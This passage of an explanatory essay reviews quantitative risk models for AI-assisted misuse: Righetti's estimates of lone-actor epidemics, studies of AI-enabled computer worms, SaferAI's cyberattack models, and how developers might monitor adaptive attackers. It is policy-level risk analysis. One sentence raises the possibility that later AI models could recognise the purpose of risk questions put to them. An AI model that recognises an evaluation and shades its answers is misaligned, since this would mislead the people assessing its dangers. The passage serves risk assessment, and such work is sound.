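Righetti then supposes that an AI system with no safeguards passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus about as complex as influenza. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory.

He raises the share able to make a virus to 40% for PhDs, 11% for graduates and 1% for everyone else. He also doubles the share of the last two groups who try, since more people may attempt something that has become easier. He leaves the share who get past other obstacles unchanged because he assumes that two effects cancel out. AI would help with planning, but the newly capable people would be less exceptional than those who could succeed without it.

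| | Without AI help | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attacks by PhDs | 0.0060 | 0.0121 |
| Expected attacks by graduates | 0.0020 | 0.0436 |
| Expected attacks by everyone else | 0.0007 | 0.0132 |
| Chance of an epidemic, multiplied by hand | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| Righetti's median | 0.15% | 1.0% |

The PhDs' share of the attacks falls from 70% to 18%, and graduates become the largest source of danger. After this change, an assessor who had correctly focused on the PhDs would need to focus on graduates instead.

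The hand calculation for the AI scenario gives a result well above Righetti's 1.0%, partly because his figures are inconsistent. He puts the share of graduates who get past the other obstacles at 33% in his summary, 26% in his detailed tables, and 50% in the accompanying text. Using 26% for both groups without PhDs lowers the result to 1.1%, while using 50% would raise it to 2.0%.

The rest of the gap probably comes from how he combines uncertain inputs. His appendix describes most of them as skewed distributions, in which a few values are far above the rest. He draws from these distributions 100,000 times and reports the median result. In a skewed distribution like these, the average is higher than the median. For example, a quantity equally likely to be 1, 2 or 12 has a median of 2 and an average of 5. Several of his printed inputs are closer to averages than to medians, so their product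 tends to exceed the median of the simulations.

Righetti expects an epidemic of this kind to kill 2.5 million people on average, and reports a median of 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI help and 14,000 in the AI scenario. Anyone comparing the risk with the cost of a safeguard needs the average over the uncertainty rather than the median. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution that fits his reported ranges, that average is about four times the median, or more than 50,000 deaths a year in the AI scenario. Most of it comes from a small chance that several inputs are high at once, which is the tail risk that worst-actor reasoning is meant to find.

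Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario is 0.15% to 13% a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters each spent about five hours reviewing the model, and their median estimates were 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it. They had read a draft of his reasoning, which may have drawn their answers towards his. In an earlier survey, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who had not seen his estimates gave medians of about 0.3% and 2%, but for a broader question that included laboratory accidents. Forecasters can also disagree strongly even when the medians are similar, and some of the 11 reviewers gave ranges for the same input that did not overlap.

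### How many people would try

The result depends more on how many people would try than on anything a capability test measures. The next table varies one input at a time across Righetti's range and keeps the others at their baseline values. The first four rows change the figures only for PhDs, and the last changes them for everyone.

| Input | Range | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
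| Number of PhDs | 40,000 to 400,000 | 0.08% to 0.37% |
| Share able to make a virus | 5% to 50% | 0.08% to 0.35% |
| Share who get past other obstacles | 40% to 100% | 0.12% to 0.23% |
| Share who try in a year | 0.03 to 3 per million | 0.06% to 1.3% |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 0.09% to 0.35% |

In Righetti's hand calculation, nearly half of the increase he attributes to AI comes from his assumption that AI would make more people willing to attack, which no laboratory trial could confirm. If he had left the share who try unchanged, the result for the AI scenario would be 0.8% instead of 1.4%. He finds a similar interaction in his simulations. Raising graduates' laboratory success to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness to one in a million leaves them below 33,000, but doing both raises them above 100,000.

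There is little evidence on the share of people who try. One database lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which terrorists or criminals pursued biological agents other than toxins. Righetti converts these into roughly one attempt a year per 100 million graduates. But databases miss plots that failed early or that the police kept quiet. Public sources record about eight incidents in the United States this century involving the poison ricin, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

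He also compares epidemic terrorism with other rare violence, including plots to assassinate US presidents. His main text puts the rate of such plots at about one in 10 million people a year. His appendix uses the same 32 plots but gives a rate of one in 400 million, which is 40 times lower and is consistent with the size of the US population since 1945. The appendix's overall estimate of intent is one in a billion people a year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The model's rate for graduates, about one in 33 million, is above that range.

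The next table shows how much this matters. The first and last rows apply a single rate to everybody in both scenarios.

| Share who try in a year | Chance of an epidemic without AI help | Chance in the AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| Righetti's rates | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| One in a million | 3% | 25% |

Two people could agree about everything an AI system can do and still disagree about the risk by a factor of nearly a thousand. The many-users formula has the same weakness, since nobody has measured its p either. Righetti considers the evidence weakest on the share who try and on whether known viruses would spread among people. He expects research to narrow the uncertainty about intent less than that about most other inputs, although governments may have private data.

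### Two counts of capable Americans

Specialists also disagree about how many people could carry out an attack now. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans have the skill and laboratory access to misuse a virus's genetic sequence.

Matt Sharkey of RAND began with about 100,000 faculty members and doctoral students in the life sciences. He estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 of them had the skills and equipment to be technically capable. He thought about a third of these could work out the method from published sources, which left 6,000 to 10,000. Including people at private companies might make the total one and a half to three times as large.

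Michael Montague started with a larger group of 400,000 to 700,000 people, including technicians and people in industry. He estimated that one in ten has the knowledge needed for a particularly difficult step, one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and one person in 100 could work there unsupervised for long enough. Multiplying these shares leaves 40 to 70 people.

Sharkey and Montague disagreed mainly about how hard that step is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night. Montague also treats his three shares as unrelated. If half of the people with the knowledge worked in properly equipped laboratories, instead of one in ten, his count would rise to between 200 and 350, still far below Sharkey's.

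Righetti multiplies his American figures by about 3.5 to cover the world, so his 20,100 capable PhDs include roughly 6,000 Americans, which is close to Sharkey's count. Using Montague's number instead would cut the baseline from 0.17% to about 0.05%, and further if the same doubts applied to people without PhDs. However, it would also make AI's potential effect larger in relative terms.

### Models of cyberattacks

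Estimates of intent have more evidence behind them in cybersecurity. Halstead and Righetti examine worms that spread from computer to computer and encrypt, wipe or corrupt data in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026). They estimate that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively, and that slightly different versions could have caused around $100 billion.

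Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected tens of millions of systems. Better security then made this much harder, and states carried out the more recent major attacks. Halstead and Righetti conclude that many people would release worms again if AI removed the technical barrier. The historical record is better evidence for this than anything available for biological attacks, because it shows what people did when they had the ability. It is less clear how many of today's hackers would want to destroy data, now that they can earn money by demanding ransoms.

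Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering in each round. In one scenario, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could use AI to develop the most powerful kind of exploit within three months, and developers released the models as open weights without safeguards. The median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high as in a scenario without further AI progress. Median expected damage was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars.

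The participants largely agreed on the total but disagreed about its parts, especially how willing states would be to release such worms and how capable middling attackers are. They also disagreed about how much safeguards or a four-month head start for defenders would help. The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level of ability in 2031. Halstead and Righetti now think this estimate is too late, because the survey predates Claude Mythos, which showed how quickly AI was improving at developing exploits.

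SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, builds models of several kinds of cyberattack. As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, analysts choose a scenario with a particular attacker, target and route, and use past incidents to estimate how often such attacks happen and succeed. Experts then use an AI system's scores on hacking tests to estimate how it would change each factor in the sum over attackers, including the chance of success at each step of the attack. Small improvements can compound across the steps. If an attack has five steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 60% to 70%, the chance of completing the attack more than doubles, from 8% to 17%.

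That calculation assumes the steps are independent, but an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is often good at the others. Suppose a system is equally likely to be strong, with a 50% chance of success at each of two steps, or weak, with a 10% chance at each. The average for each step is 30%, and multiplying the averages gives 9%. The true chance of completing both steps is 13%, the average of 25% for a strong system and 1% for a weak one.

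A Bayesian network can represent such links. It is a diagram in which each factor's probabilities depend on the factors leading into it. Jackson and other researchers have proposed using one to estimate whether an AI-assisted cyber threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a pause or an audit. The network can include defences as well as attacks, and analysts can update it after new tests or incidents. But a factor with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it is poorly suited to modelling a contest in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

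SaferAI's approach is better suited to finding the step where a safeguard would help most, while the network is designed to determine whether total risk exceeds a threshold. Jackson and colleagues therefore expect the field to need several models. Their view draws on experience with both approaches, since Krystal Jackson led the work on the network and co-author Malcolm Murray led SaferAI's.

### Separating the writers of scenarios from the estimators

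All these models can include only dangers that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that have happened. An analyst who relies on past events ignores the first two classes. Writing scenarios moves events from the first class into the second, where analysts can estimate their probability and cost.

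Carpenter and colleagues propose giving these two jobs to different people. One team writes detailed accounts of catastrophes, including their causes and what might have prevented them. An independent group of insurance underwriters then estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, and officials combine the results. The process repeats, with each group learning from the other's work.

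They start from a standard insurance formula for total losses over a period:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the random number of catastrophes, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes happen at a steady rate and their size doesn't depend on how many there are, the expected total loss is the expected number of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss per catastrophe. Estimating the loss from a catastrophe requires a description of what happens in it, which the scenario provides.

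US terrorism insurance provides a partial precedent. Insurers have to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks that the government describes in detail. One in 2024 was a car bomb that spread radioactive material at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the date, time and wind direction specified. The insurers estimated property damage, lost business and workers' claims. The published instructions for this scenario call for estimates of the losses but not of the attack's likelihood, so they cover only half of the underwriters' job.

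People who have spent weeks inventing an attack may become attached to it, and using independent underwriters should reduce that bias. But the Istanbul experiment suggests that a vivid story can still bias the underwriters, and Carpenter and colleagues want the scenarios to be rich in causal detail. The underwriters could therefore estimate the chance of the harm occurring by any route before they read a scenario.

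They would also need to decide which events each scenario represents. A bombing at a particular street corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so a useful probability has to cover a class of similar attacks. If two scenarios belong to overlapping classes, adding their probabilities counts some attacks twice.

### Opponents who adapt

Some risk analysts object to giving attackers fixed probabilities. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis* (2011) that methods developed for engineered systems don't generally suit terrorism, because terrorists can research their options and learn about the defences before choosing. They may also know things that the defenders don't, so even well-calibrated experts can give probabilities that differ from those the attackers act on. A 2008 review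 by the US National Academies made a similar criticism of the government's bioterrorism risk assessment and recommended models that treat terrorists as intelligent opponents who watch the country's defences and pursue their own aims.

An example with invented figures shows the problem. A developer can closely monitor only one of two types of misuse, A or B, at a time. A successful type A attack costs $10 million and a successful type B attack costs $5 million. Monitoring stops any attack of the type it covers. In the past, 80% of attackers have chosen A.

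| Developer's policy | Average loss per attack if attackers keep to past habits | Average loss if they choose the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Always monitor A | $1 million | $5 million |
| Monitor A two thirds of the time, at random | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |

With fixed probabilities, always monitoring A looks best by far. But attackers who notice the policy will switch to B, and the loss will rise to five times what the developer expected. The random policy leaves attackers with nothing to gain by switching, but if they never adapt, it leads to a larger loss than always monitoring A.

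Game theory provides a way to calculate such policies, and it answers part of the objection. But it requires the developer to know what attackers value and how much they know about its defences. A game in which every attacker knows everything and wants to do the most damage relies on another worst-actor assumption. If the developer doesn't know what attackers want, the uncertainty about intent remains in the model's assumptions about what they value.

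Righetti's model accounts for adaptation by doubling the number of graduates and others who attempt an attack when it becomes easier. It doesn't include attackers who switch from a protected AI model to an open-weight one, or a government that tightens its controls after the first attempt. Analysts could rerun such a risk model for each change, but Jackson and colleagues doubt that risk modelers have the resources to keep up.

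### False precision and the record of forecasts

A figure such as 1.05% can look more exact than it is. The reviewers' uncertainty grows at each stage of Righetti's model. Their median range spans a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, about 100 for the chance of an epidemic and about 1,000 for expected deaths.

Ranges and sensitivity tests are the usual remedy. They can show which guess a conclusion depends on, as the tables for intent do. But a range can be too narrow, because it reflects only the uncertainty that the analyst has put into the model. If the model's structure is wrong, the true value may lie outside the range. Righetti therefore also asked the reviewers for a final judgement that could differ from what their own inputs implied.

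Dividing a risk into many steps can also make the estimate too low. People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, and they may forget that someone who has completed the hard steps is unusually capable. Righetti warned his reviewers about both mistakes. One reviewer still said they lost track of their own opinion while working through the model, and several doubted that the share of attackers who get past practical obstacles was a useful input.

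Past expert forecasts give little reason for confidence. In a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five years at 50%, according to Righetti. No such attack caused mass casualties in that time. Insurgents in Iraq did use chlorine in several bombings in 2006 and 2007, so whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as a chemical attack. A single forecast of 50% also can't show much about accuracy, because it is compatible with either outcome.

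Righetti notes that two specialists on nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions with similar models, and that the same happened with estimates of laboratory accidents. A shared formula still makes it easier to see where people disagree.

### What nobody has validated

Nobody has been able to test these models against the events they are meant to predict. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but there has been no AI-enabled epidemic to compare with Righetti's estimates. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describe the dilemma that analysts can't show a model of a catastrophe is accurate without the catastrophes it is supposed to help prevent.

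Researchers can validate some parts of the estimate. Laboratory trials can measure the share of novices who succeed, and security exercises can measure how many attackers get past a defence. Cyber incidents are common enough to test some forecasts, although sources disagree widely about the damage and seldom record whether the attacker used AI. Estimating uplift requires knowing what attackers could do without AI, which will become harder to find out as more of them adopt it.

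Expert judgement fills most of the remaining gaps, but experts are scarce. Some researchers, including some at SaferAI, have therefore tried using language models as simulated experts. The models can produce consistent and plausible answers, but nobody has shown that their estimates of AI risk are accurate. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also circular, especially if later models can recognise the purpose of the question.

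Adding detail to a risk model doesn't necessarily improve it. A model with five inputs has ten pairs of inputs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45, yet most analysts assume that the inputs are independent. Workshop participants thought that a very detailed model could create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. They also thought that many current risk models cover so few scenarios that their totals are in effect lower bounds. Developers can use a lower bound to help choose between safeguards, but not to show that an AI model is safe to release.

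Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Even if the models give different estimates of the risk, the same safeguard may reduce it most in all of them. The estimates of lone-actor epidemics show a similar pattern. In the AI scenario, Righetti's median rises sevenfold, his reviewers' sixfold and that of the earlier, larger survey about sevenfold, although their starting points range from 0.1% to 0.3%. The median among the six subject experts, however, rises only threefold.

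Ratios are more stable than totals because some errors cancel out. If Righetti's estimate of the share of people who try is ten times too high in every group and both scenarios, his estimate of the total risk is also ten times too high, but the proportional increase from AI stays the same. The finding that more than 80% of the attacks in the AI scenario come from people without a biology PhD also stays the same, and it is a reason to aim safeguards at them. But a developer needs the total to decide whether a safeguard is worth $100 million a year.
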